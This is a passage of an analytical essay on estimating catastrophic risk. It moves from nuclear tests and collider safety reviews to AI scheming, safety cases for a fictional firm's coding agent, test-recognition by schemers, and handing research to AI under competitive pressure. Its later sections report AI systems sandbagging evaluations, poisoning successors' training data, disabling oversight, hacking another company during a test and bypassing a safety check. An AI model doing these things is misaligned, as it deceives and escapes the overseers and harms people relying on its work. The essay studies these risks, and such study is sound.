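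In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) reject the usual explanation, repeated by Ord and colleagues, that the designers assumed lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel, was inert, but it helped to produce the explosion. Bates and Chadwick work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. Physicists there did know little about lithium-7 at the time, and between March and July 1954 their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. But when Bates and Chadwick's colleagues simulated the test with modern programs, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. They asked the rival laboratory at Livermore to check, and it got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect another weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure,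 and think the real reason may never be known.

Castle Bravo is still a good example of a failed prediction by experts who knew that the stakes were high. The yield was almost twice the top of their range, so the range did not allow for the ways the whole prediction could be wrong. The correction makes the example more worrying, if anything, because physicists and historians were wrong for decades about which assumption had failed. A safety panel that relied on their explanation would have guarded against the wrong mistake. However, a single failure does not show how often such predictions fail.

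### The collider reviews

In the late 1990s, physicists were preparing to collide gold nuclei at Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State. Some people feared that the collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Theory gave strong reasons to think this could not happen. To avoid relying on theory alone, two groups of physicists also looked for evidence in nature.

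Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If these collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist and far more stars would explode. Arnon Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode to derive an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance that ten years of experiments would quickly destroy the Earth. Wit Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, and the bounds in their revised paper ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were.

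These are upper bounds, and the real risk may well have been zero. But Kent argues that someone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would proceed if the risk were exactly that high. The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because at the level of risk used to derive the bounds, cosmic rays would have created an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

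A further flaw went unnoticed for five years while RHIC was running. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the hazard itself could bias the evidence from the Earth's survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The original argument was flawed, but correcting it gave no reason for alarm, which illustrates that P(X | not-A) can be very small.

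### Setting the limit before the estimate

Kent's main criticism was that nobody had decided how small the risk needed to be. Busza and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, although if the risk were as high as their own bound allowed, one catastrophe would be expected in that time. Busza and colleagues later removed the reassuring remarks, but Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

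Kent proposes starting from expected deaths instead. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing all six billion people then alive means 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks RHIC would clearly never have received approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to large losses, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths. A bound of 2 in 100 million was therefore not reassuring enough by itself.

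The method gives a limit as soon as people agree on how many expected deaths would be acceptable:

| Standard | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| One expected death from the experiment | about 1.6 in 10 billion |
| British policy on nuclear waste | about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year |
| The same policy, counting future generations | about 1 in 10²² per year |

The second row comes from a rule that people near a waste site should not face more than a one in a million chance per year of an event that would typically kill about five of them. Kent considers the third row more controversial because it is based on the assumptions that humanity would otherwise survive for about a billion years and that the loss of people who will never exist counts as a harm.

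He wants people with no stake in the experiment to debate the limit and, as far as possible, agree on it before anyone estimates the risk. Otherwise, scientists who want to proceed can call whatever figure they get acceptable. In Buck's story, Compton chose his limit first, but he judged the risk himself and never published the calculation that supposedly showed the risk was below the limit.

One objection is that the method ignores the benefits of the experiment. Kent partly accepts this, since a physics experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that could justify some risk. But he points out that this would show only that the risk was worth taking, whereas the public had heard that it was negligible. If benefits count, the limit also has to change with them. An atomic bomb might have seemed worth a larger risk in 1942, when Germany might have built one first, than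 in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered.

Some physicists and administrators preferred to compare the risk with natural ones. Under this "asteroid test", an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid impact, which has a chance of roughly one in a billion per year of doing so. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

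### When several arguments are enough

Kent's limits are so low that a single argument can hardly ever meet them once the chance of a flaw is included. One remedy is to use several arguments that would each be enough alone. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this in 2008 for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, where the fear was that collisions might create a black hole. As Ord and colleagues explain, they argued in three stages:

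1. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have created similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety.
3. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or also destroy certain dense stars, which astronomers can see have survived.

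Suppose each of the three arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three arguments are flawed is 1 in a billion. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 100, this possibility adds only 1 in 100 billion to the risk, which meets the limit of one expected death.

But suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that would undermine all three at once, perhaps in a theory they share. This contributes 1 in 10 million, 10,000 times as much and far above the limit. To meet the limit, the chance of a shared mistake would have to be below about 1 in 60 million. Adding another argument that used the same theory would not help.

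Kent raises this problem for RHIC. The evidence from the Moon and stars was meant to guard against errors in the theory, but the physicists had used theory to predict how strangelets from cosmic rays would behave. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, using different theories and models, and appointing a "red" team to argue for the danger. These measures can remove many mistakes, although colleagues with the same training may still miss the same ones.

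The director can reach a very small probability only if a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if every argument failed. She might show this by listing the conditions a catastrophe would require. For the strangelet disaster, strange matter would have to be stable, strangelets would have to be able to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to produce them. They would then have to survive being slowed down and set off a runaway reaction. If these five conditions were independent and each had a 1 in 10 chance, the disaster would have a 1 in 100,000 chance. But Kent notes that the last two would be plausible if the first three were true, so the figure could be closer to 1 in 1,000.

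Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC's safety report had done enough. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. On those assumptions, the chance of disaster if the report was flawed would still have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. They are right that someone had to defend the figure, though one may find 0.15% generous for a disaster that requires so much unknown physics.

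### Whether this reasoning forbids everything

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats Pascal's mugging as an objection to precaution, since giving weight to tiny probabilities might prohibit almost anything. No argument is certain to be sound, so nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world.

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so the risks of dropping it and of keeping hold of it cancel out, like the two stories about the village well. This is persuasive for pencils but not for the first atomic test, because Teller had described how a bomb might ignite the air and nobody had a comparable account of how leaving it untested could cause a catastrophe. In cases between these two, a planner has to judge, without help from the formula, whether a proposed mechanism is plausible enough that the risks no longer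 cancel out.

The argument does not make every small probability suspect. Lottery organisers can rely on odds of less than one in a million because they understand the draw and have run it many times. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, and a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million. The combined estimate is then about 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

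Kent heard a similar complaint, that his limits were Utopian and would halt progress. He thought it premature to accept this before anyone had identified activities that the limits would wrongly prevent. He believed that more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have considerably lowered the bounds on the risk at RHIC.

The main drawback of further study would have been delay, which a planner can weigh against the expected deaths it would prevent. Suppose a year of study would reveal the danger in 99% of cases where there is one, and the laboratory would then cancel the experiment. With six billion people at risk and a credence of 1 in 100,000 that the danger is real, waiting would prevent about 59,400 expected deaths, so going ahead at once would be very hard to justify. At a credence of one in a trillion, waiting would prevent about 0.006 expected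 deaths, and the laboratory could reasonably decide not to wait if it left future generations out of the calculation.

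## A coding agent that may be covertly misaligned

An AI system, unlike nitrogen, might behave differently when it is being tested. The physicists of 1945 had to allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. A company testing an AI system also has to consider whether the system has worked out which results the company hopes to see and is producing them to serve some other goal.

Covert misalignment is also called scheming. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define it as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, where "strategically" means carrying out plans with several steps. This definition excludes systems that make careless mistakes or openly pursue the wrong goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more narrowly, for a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself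 or other AI systems. He compares this to a campaigning politician who claims to care deeply about a voter's pet issue.

### What a company assumes when it trusts its agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision. Let S be the proposition that a company's coding agent is scheming. If the company plans as if S is false, it takes the agent's test results at face value. When the agent does badly on a hacking test, the company concludes that the agent is bad at hacking, without considering whether it held back. The company also assumes that flaws in the agent's code are accidental, so it looks only for the kinds that arise by accident. It may also let the agent help build later AI systems, perhaps by preparing their training data.

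Balesni and colleagues describe how each kind of trust could go wrong. A system that is highly capable of cyberattacks might pass for a medium risk because it underperformed on purpose. Another might corrupt its successor's training data without anyone noticing. This would be especially hard to put right, because the company would have made further plans that rely on its assumption and might go on to use the corrupted successor to check the next system.

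The assumption can also seem to confirm itself. If the agent writes some of the tests or summarises their results, part of the company's evidence that the agent is honest comes from the agent.

### RobotCorp and the limit of 1 in 40,000

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through such a decision for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. The researchers drafted a safety case to find out whether this could be safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

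The case has to show that three months of using the agent carries less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm, defined as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Barrett and colleagues count harm over the whole life of the products, so they would include a robot killing someone six years from now because of code the agent writes this month. They divide the total allowed probability among the possible causes, much as the aircraft rules do.

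| Cause of the harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Any cause | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| – mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| – scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

These limits can be added together only if each accident is counted under exactly one cause. Barrett and colleagues therefore assign an accident with several causes to the dominant one, but have not yet tested this rule on such accidents.

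They list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as a weakness of their case. The aircraft limit, by contrast, started from an accident rate. Their figure is also not a break-even probability, because they did not weigh the agent's benefits against the harm it could cause. Suppose the agent would save RobotCorp $1 million in three months, and the only possible harm was a $10 million loss that RobotCorp would bear. The company would break even at a 10% chance of harm, which is 4,000 times the limit for scheming. A much stricter limit seems right when the people in danger are other companies' workers, who gain little from faster programming, but this does not explain why it should be 1 in 40,000 rather than 1 in 4,000.

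A scheming agent could harm people through the robots' code, or harm RobotCorp directly by interfering with the company's systems, such as its finances. Barrett and colleagues have not yet divided the 1 in 40,000 allowance between these two routes. But the limit they state for the robots' code is already 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for direct harm to RobotCorp.

Barrett and colleagues at first hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 is not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming. But that argument was about Google's internal use of the model, and they took "severe harm" in it to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. They also judged that the argument's tests only weakly supported its strongest claims.

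They examined it for two kinds of premise that need not be literally true. A "useful assumption" is much like a planning assumption. A "felicitous falsehood" is a deliberate simplification that is true enough to help people understand something, as when physicists ignore friction. They tested four simplifications from the DeepMind argument, including the idea that an AI system's ability to act unnoticed resembles a human's. None qualified as a felicitous falsehood, because three had too little evidence behind them and the researchers had already replaced the fourth.

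They then based most of the case on checking the agent's code and physically limiting the robots. Much of the evidence for these safeguards does not exist yet, so they changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on them.

### The probability of scheming and the probability of harm

Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent is misaligned and try to show that it would do no harm anyway. Balesni and colleagues offer a formula that shows what this leaves open:

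P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

The first two terms multiply to P(S), the probability that the agent is scheming. If RobotCorp takes P(S) to be 1, the chance of harm given scheming must be below 1 in 40,000. If P(S) is 25%, that chance only has to be below 1 in 10,000. RobotCorp can therefore meet its limit even with an agent that is very probably scheming, provided it makes harm from a scheming agent unlikely enough.

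Only a low P(S) would allow the company to plan as if S were false. Suppose P(S) is 25% and the safeguards reduce the chance of harm given scheming to 1 in 20,000. The risk from scheming in the agent's current job is then 1 in 80,000, half the limit. A manager sees this figure, wrongly concludes that the agent is unlikely to be scheming, and asks it to prepare training data for its successor. The safeguards on the robots don't protect this work, and P(S) is still 25%. If a schemer would have a 10% chance of causing unacceptable harm in the new job, the risk is 1 in 40, a thousand times the limit.

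Barrett and colleagues recognise this limit. They compared their case with official British guidance on disloyal employees, which lists capability, opportunity and motivation as the conditions for malign behaviour, and found that their case contained little about motivation. They had good reason to avoid the subject. Balesni and colleagues think the science of alignment is too new for alignment to be the core of a safety case, and Barrett and colleagues know of no developer that has published a case for its customers that a model is safe because it is aligned. Even so, completing the case successfully would give RobotCorp no new reason to stop planning for scheming.

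The highest acceptable P(S) depends on what the agent could do. For work in which a schemer would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, P(S) could be as high as 2.5%. If RobotCorp had no safeguards and thought a schemer would certainly cause such harm, P(S) would have to be below 1 in 40,000.

### From one in four to 1 in 40,000

Estimating how much evidence this would take requires a starting credence. Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25% that a system would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later. He assumes that the system is coherently goal-directed, understands that it is an AI in training, and is somewhat better than humans. He also assumes that its developers use standard methods, including human feedback on varied, long real-world tasks. RobotCorp's agent may not fit these conditions, so 25% is only an example here.

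Carlsmith is concerned mainly because performing well in training may help a system gain power, whatever its ultimate goals. If so, far more goals would lead a system to scheme than would lead it to perform equally well without scheming, and training might produce a schemer for that reason alone.

He also gives reasons to be less worried. Scheming might not work, because training could keep changing the system's goals even while it performed well. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which may lower the system's performance, and training favours systems that perform better. Developers might be able to increase this performance penalty deliberately.

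Evidence changes a credence according to how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Call the agent honest if it is not scheming. Then

odds of S after the evidence = odds of S before × P(evidence | S) / P(evidence | honest)

A credence of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 1 in 40,000 is odds of 1 to 39,999. The evidence therefore has to be about 13,000 times more likely if the agent is honest than if it is scheming.

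Tests could supply that much evidence quickly if they were independent. Suppose an honest agent always passes a certain kind of test and a schemer passes half the time. Each pass then halves the odds of scheming. After 14 passes, the odds have fallen by a factor of 16,384, and the credence is about 1 in 49,000. Someone who started at 1% would need nine tests and someone who started at 50% would need 16, so even a large disagreement about the starting credence makes little difference to the number of tests.

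Real tests also give false alarms. If an honest agent fails a test one time in ten, the company needs 17 passes, and an honest agent has only about a one in six chance of getting them all. The company would have to decide in advance how to respond to a single failure. Otherwise, it could explain away every failure as a false alarm.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

The tests are not independent if a schemer can tell it is being tested. Balesni and colleagues think the most worrying schemers would keep the same goals from one interaction to the next. Such a system has the same reason to behave well on the fourteenth test as on the first.

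Let r be the probability that a schemer recognises the whole set of tests and passes them all. If it does not, it still passes each test half the time. The chance that a schemer passes n tests is then

P(passes all n | S) = r + (1 − r) × 0.5ⁿ

As the company runs more tests, the second part soon becomes tiny, but r stays the same. Starting from 25%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a schemer recognises the tests | Credence in scheming after 14 passes | After 100 passes |
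|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 49,000 | about 1 in 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 31 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |
| Certain | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

If r is 1 in 10, another 86 tests make no noticeable difference. Testing alone could bring the credence down to 1 in 40,000 only if r were below about 1 in 13,000. The chance that the method fails altogether soon matters more than the result it gives, as with the safety panel's calculation for a physics experiment.

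There is evidence that r is not tiny for current systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models read transcripts and distinguished tests from real use with high sensitivity. This does not show that any of them would exploit the ability, but r concerns what a schemer would do, and a schemer has a reason to exploit it. Barrett and colleagues raise the same problem for the DeepMind argument, and add that its two main claims about the model's abilities rest on the same method of testing, so both fail if that method misleads.

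A company could try to measure r by running its tests on systems known to be misaligned. In 2024 Anthropic sketched a safety case that relies on reading a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Researchers would deliberately make three models misaligned and check that the method detects all of them. That would be useful, but detecting all three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 13,000, the researchers would need about 40,000 misaligned models and no misses. The models would also have to resemble schemers that arise by accident, and nobody knows what those would be like.

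Some of the evidence would therefore have to come from a theory of how training shapes a system's goals. Balesni and colleagues suggest that researchers might learn which features of training have produced scheming before, and then show that a new system's training lacks them. Such an argument does not depend on how the agent behaves when watched. But suppose the argument would be conclusive if sound, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, in which case the credence would stay at 25%. RobotCorp's credence would then be 1 in 4,000, still ten times too high. It would also need good tests that work even if the theory is wrong.

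### Whether a clean result is reassuring

Carlsmith points out that schemers would pretend to be aligned on tests designed to reveal their motives, so it may be very hard to tell whether training has produced one. One might go further and argue that a perfect record from a highly capable agent is itself suspicious, because a skilled schemer would have one.

This cannot be right if a poor record would be suspicious too. A person's credence before a test must equal the average of her possible credences afterwards, weighted by how probable each result is. So if failing a test would raise her credence in scheming, passing it must lower her credence, even if only slightly.

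But the suspicion is partly right. Suppose RobotCorp thinks there is a 75% chance its agent is honest, a 15% chance it is a clumsy schemer who would fail the tests, and a 10% chance it is a skilled schemer who would pass. The agent passes. This rules out the clumsy schemer, so the probability of scheming falls from 25% to about 12%, but the probability of a skilled schemer rises from 10% to about 12%.

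The risk of harm can rise as well. Suppose a clumsy schemer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, because somebody would soon catch it, and a skilled one has a 1 in 10 chance. After a clean test result, the overall chance of harm from using the agent rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. RobotCorp now has better reason to think that its agent is honest, but if it looks only at the probability of scheming, it will miss that the case for keeping the agent away from the robots has also become slightly stronger.

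If the larger models in a family suddenly do worse than the smaller ones on a difficult task, they may be deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's sketches treat such a drop as a warning sign. By the same reasoning, the company should be somewhat reassured if it looks for a drop and doesn't find one.

A clean record in real use raises the same doubts as a clean test. A schemer waiting for a better opportunity would behave well for months. If a schemer had a 10% chance of revealing itself by now, an uneventful period lowers the odds of scheming by only a tenth. The record is better evidence about the probability of harm than about scheming, because nothing terrible happened under the existing safeguards.

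### Whether people read too much into evidence of scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think researchers have been too quick to find scheming. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". By 1978 many scientists believed they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim may also have learned only that signing a lot brought food, and its longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

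Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming. Some of it relies on striking anecdotes from a model's transcripts, without a control condition to show how often the same thing would happen for more ordinary reasons. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then showed it that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, but that may show only that it follows emphatic instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability (whether a system can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to do it). A model that underperforms when told to has shown that it can underperform, but not that it tends to.

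If Summerfield and colleagues are right, a dramatic transcript should not raise anyone's credence in scheming very much, but that credence need not be close to zero. They say that the research is not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way, and that they do not aim to dismiss the risk. They think scheming is possible in principle, partly because models trained by trial and error often pursue a badly specified goal in unwanted ways, and partly because the models' training data contain many examples of people scheming.

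Their criticism also weakens the evidence from clean results. Suppose honest agents fail a test 40% of the time, because it is confusing, and schemers fail it 50% of the time. A failure is then weak evidence of scheming, and a pass is weak evidence of honesty, since an honest agent is only 1.2 times as likely as a schemer to pass. Even if every test were independent, it would take 53 passes in a row to lower the probability of scheming from 25% to 1 in 40,000, and an honest agent would almost certainly fail long before that. A sceptic who thinks the tests are poor therefore can't use an agent's passes to rule out scheming.

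More systematic measurement may help. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on 29 tasks that measured misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and the ability to escape monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they considered a system dangerous only if it has all three. The product had a correlation of 0.84 with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases. Similarly capable models could differ a good deal, which suggests that capability alone does not determine the risk.

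But the score ranks models and is not a probability. If one model has half the score of another, its probability might be far above or far below 1 in 40,000. And because Huang and colleagues multiply the scores, a model that successfully hid its motives could get a low overall score even if it was very capable.

### How developers state the risk

In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic said that a safety case should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. It declined to name a target because the target would depend on information it did not yet have, and it gave no probabilities for the steps of its arguments. It also said that none of the sketches fully succeeded. Anthropic was candid, and making up a number would not have been better. But a company that waits for the evidence before choosing a limit is open to Kent's criticism of the physicists, that people who want to proceed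 can see how large the risk is and then call it acceptable.

By 2026 Anthropic was rating the risk in words. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes three claims, about what to expect before testing (the starting credence, in the terms used above), what the alignment tests found (the passes), and whether the model could have undermined those tests (r). The third claim rests partly on the model being unreliable on complex tasks, and this support will weaken as models improve.

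METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR added that its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It seems fair to use that record as evidence, since METR was judging the chance of catastrophe and not whether the model had hidden goals.

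METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported another "very low" rating, for a different danger.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document. The labels show that the estimate rose but not by how much. One person might use "low" for 1 in 100 and another for 1 in 100,000, so a customer like RobotCorp cannot compare the rating with its own limit. The ratings also concern catastrophes, whereas RobotCorp has to prevent a single death. Even with numbers, the ratings would not give RobotCorp the probability of scheming, because they measure harm.

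A scheming model could do much of its damage before release, while helping its developer build other systems, and a customer might overlook this danger. OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released and, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, sometimes of models it uses only internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

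In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI restricted what its research systems could reach and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Breaking into another company is an unauthorised action, but it is not necessarily scheming, because an agent that wants only a high score may break rules to get one. METR investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's scorer worked. If so, they were pursuing something close to their assigned goal by unauthorised means. Anthropic had explained milder misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 in a similar way. According to NDTV, the company's view was that the model was trying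 to complete its objective by any means possible, and that better prompts could correct this.

These explanations are plausible but hard to check. They may depend partly on what the agents wrote while working, and Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether such text shows how a model reached its decisions.

For somebody with a credence of 25% in scheming, the attack is weak evidence about hidden goals. If an honest but over-eager agent would launch such an attack 20% of the time and a schemer 30% of the time, the credence rises to 33%. But a schemer might take more care to avoid attention. If it would attack only 10% of the time, the credence falls to 14%. Neither assumption is obviously better, and both results are far above 1 in 40,000. The agents involved also belonged to another company, so RobotCorp should change its credence about its own agent by less.

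The attack is much stronger evidence about capability. Barrett and colleagues think it displayed stealth and situational awareness, and they conclude that developers of the most capable systems will probably no longer be able to argue that their models cannot scheme. Suppose someone had put P(can scheme) at 10% and P(will scheme | can scheme) at 25%, which makes P(S) 2.5%. If the attack persuades her to raise the first figure to 90% for the most capable systems, P(S) for those systems rises ninefold to 22.5%, even though she has learned nothing about any system's goals.

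A planner who had treated scheming as false because the agent lacked the capability would therefore have to reconsider that assumption. Barrett and colleagues' claim about RobotCorp's agent holds only for a particular model with particular tools and permissions, so RobotCorp has to test the agent again if any of these changes. The attack on Hugging Face would not trigger a new test, because nothing about RobotCorp's own agent has changed. RobotCorp would need another rule for responding to news about similar systems elsewhere.

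An incident still counts in RobotCorp's safety case if it is judged not to be scheming. Suppose the agent disables a slow safety check so that the robots' software will pass a speed test. If the agent was hiding a goal of its own, the resulting harm counts against the 1 in 40,000 limit for scheming. If it was only over-eager, the harm presumably counts as a mistake, which has the same limit. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tested their rule for assigning causes on mixed cases like this. Until they do, RobotCorp could make either figure look better by moving doubtful incidents to the other category, without reducing the danger to the people working beside the robots.

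## Handing research to AI systems while rivals advance

RobotCorp could always decide not to use its coding agent without putting anyone in more danger. An AI company racing against others may have no such safe option. If it moves slowly because it doubts its own systems, a less careful rival may build something more dangerous first.

### The case for an early handover

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss how such a company might stop checking its systems' work. They use "deferring" or "handing off" to AI systems to mean letting the systems do almost all the work of developing their successors, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. If the systems turned out to be scheming, the company would be in serious trouble.

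The argument for a handover is mainly about time. AI systems about as able as the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast. If staff have to understand and approve everything, much of this speed is wasted, and a rival project may cause a disaster in the meantime. Redwood Research therefore thinks a handover is probably the best strategy for a company that is very rushed and cannot get more time, though it calls the risks huge and would much prefer to have the time.

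The essay recommends handing research over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme. Companies may do the opposite, since trusting an AI system sounds more frightening than building a more powerful one.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a related plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. They assume a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and willing to spend several of those months on safety. Even then, they write, a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome". They recommend the plan only because they think a company with so little time has no better option. Their case for a handover therefore doesn't depend on showing the systems are trustworthy.

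### A threshold when both choices are dangerous

The decision depends on four probabilities:

- q is the probability that the company's systems are covertly misaligned.
- a is the chance of a catastrophe if the company trusts covertly misaligned systems.
- d is the chance of a catastrophe if it trusts aligned ones.
- w is the chance of a catastrophe if it keeps checking their work.

The danger from rivals is part of w. It is also part of d, because aligned systems might still lose the race or make a bad strategic decision. Redwood Research guesses that after a good start and with about a month's lead, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, which would put d below 10%.

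If every catastrophe is equally bad, trusting the systems is better when

q × a + (1 − q) × d < w

which, as long as a is greater than d, rearranges to

q < (w − d) / (a − d)

This is the doctor's break-even formula with checking as the precaution. Checking lowers the risk by a − w if the systems are scheming and raises it by w − d if they are aligned.

Suppose a is 90% and d is 5%. These numbers are invented, as are the values of w in the table.

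| Chance of catastrophe if the company keeps checking (w) | Trust the systems if q is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | never |
| 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 53% |

Suppose q is 12%, roughly its value for RobotCorp after one clean test in an earlier example. The company should trust its systems if w is 20% but keep checking them if w is 6%, even though only the danger outside the company differs between the two cases. In the last row, the company should trust its systems even if they are more likely than not to be scheming. Redwood Research accepts this implication and says that a company with little enough time might, as a last resort, defer to systems it thinks are probably scheming.

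Models of delegation often assume that refusing is safe. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), for example, sets the value of not deploying the system at 0, so the break-even probability depends only on how the harm of a bad action compares with the benefit of a good one. Competitors' actions don't affect that probability, whereas w can rise every time a rival releases a new model.

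When w is close to d, the threshold is too sensitive to small changes in d to be of much use. At a w of 6%, lowering d from 5% to 4% doubles the threshold to about 2%, while raising d to 6% means the company should never trust its systems. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a catastrophe to within a percentage point, so a company that thinks checking is nearly as safe as trusting aligned systems can't use this formula to justify a handover.

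Scheming can still be too likely to ignore when q is below the threshold. At a q of 12%, trusting the systems carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, most of it from scheming. The company is like Bratman's soldier, who plans his day on the assumption that he will survive it but has already written his letter. It can assume that its systems are aligned when deciding who does the research, and still take the full probability of scheming into account when deciding what to tell the government or how hard to press for a slowdown.

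### Limiting what the company delegates

A company can also hand over some tasks and keep others. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) analyse this kind of limited trust with a medical example. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. An AI system chooses whom to treat. It may be aligned and choose as well as possible, or misaligned and choose as badly as possible. The person in charge can fix the number of patients treated and limit how much the AI's information reveals about who would benefit.

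Suppose the treatment would help 16 of 36 patients. The person in charge is cautious and gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

| What the AI system may do | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose 16 patients with full information | +16 | −16 | −4 |
| Choose 6 patients with full information | +6 | −6 | −1.5 |
| Choose 6 patients with limited information | +6 | −2 | +1 |

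In the last row, the information can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but it can't identify a group in which fewer than a third would benefit. A misaligned system therefore has to help at least two of the six patients it treats. Reducing the quota from 16 to 6 without limiting the information shrinks the best and worst cases equally. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that a quota limits how much the AI system can affect the result, but doesn't make delegation safer per unit of benefit. Limiting the information does make it safer, because it takes more away from a misaligned system than from an aligned one.

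They also find that delegation is most worthwhile when the person in charge is closest to undecided. As she becomes more cautious, she stops relying on the system first for patients with a 10% chance of benefiting, then for those with a 70% chance, and last for those with a 44% chance. By analogy, an AI company might let its systems choose between two experiments when its own researchers are evenly split, and let the researchers make the decisions they are confident about.

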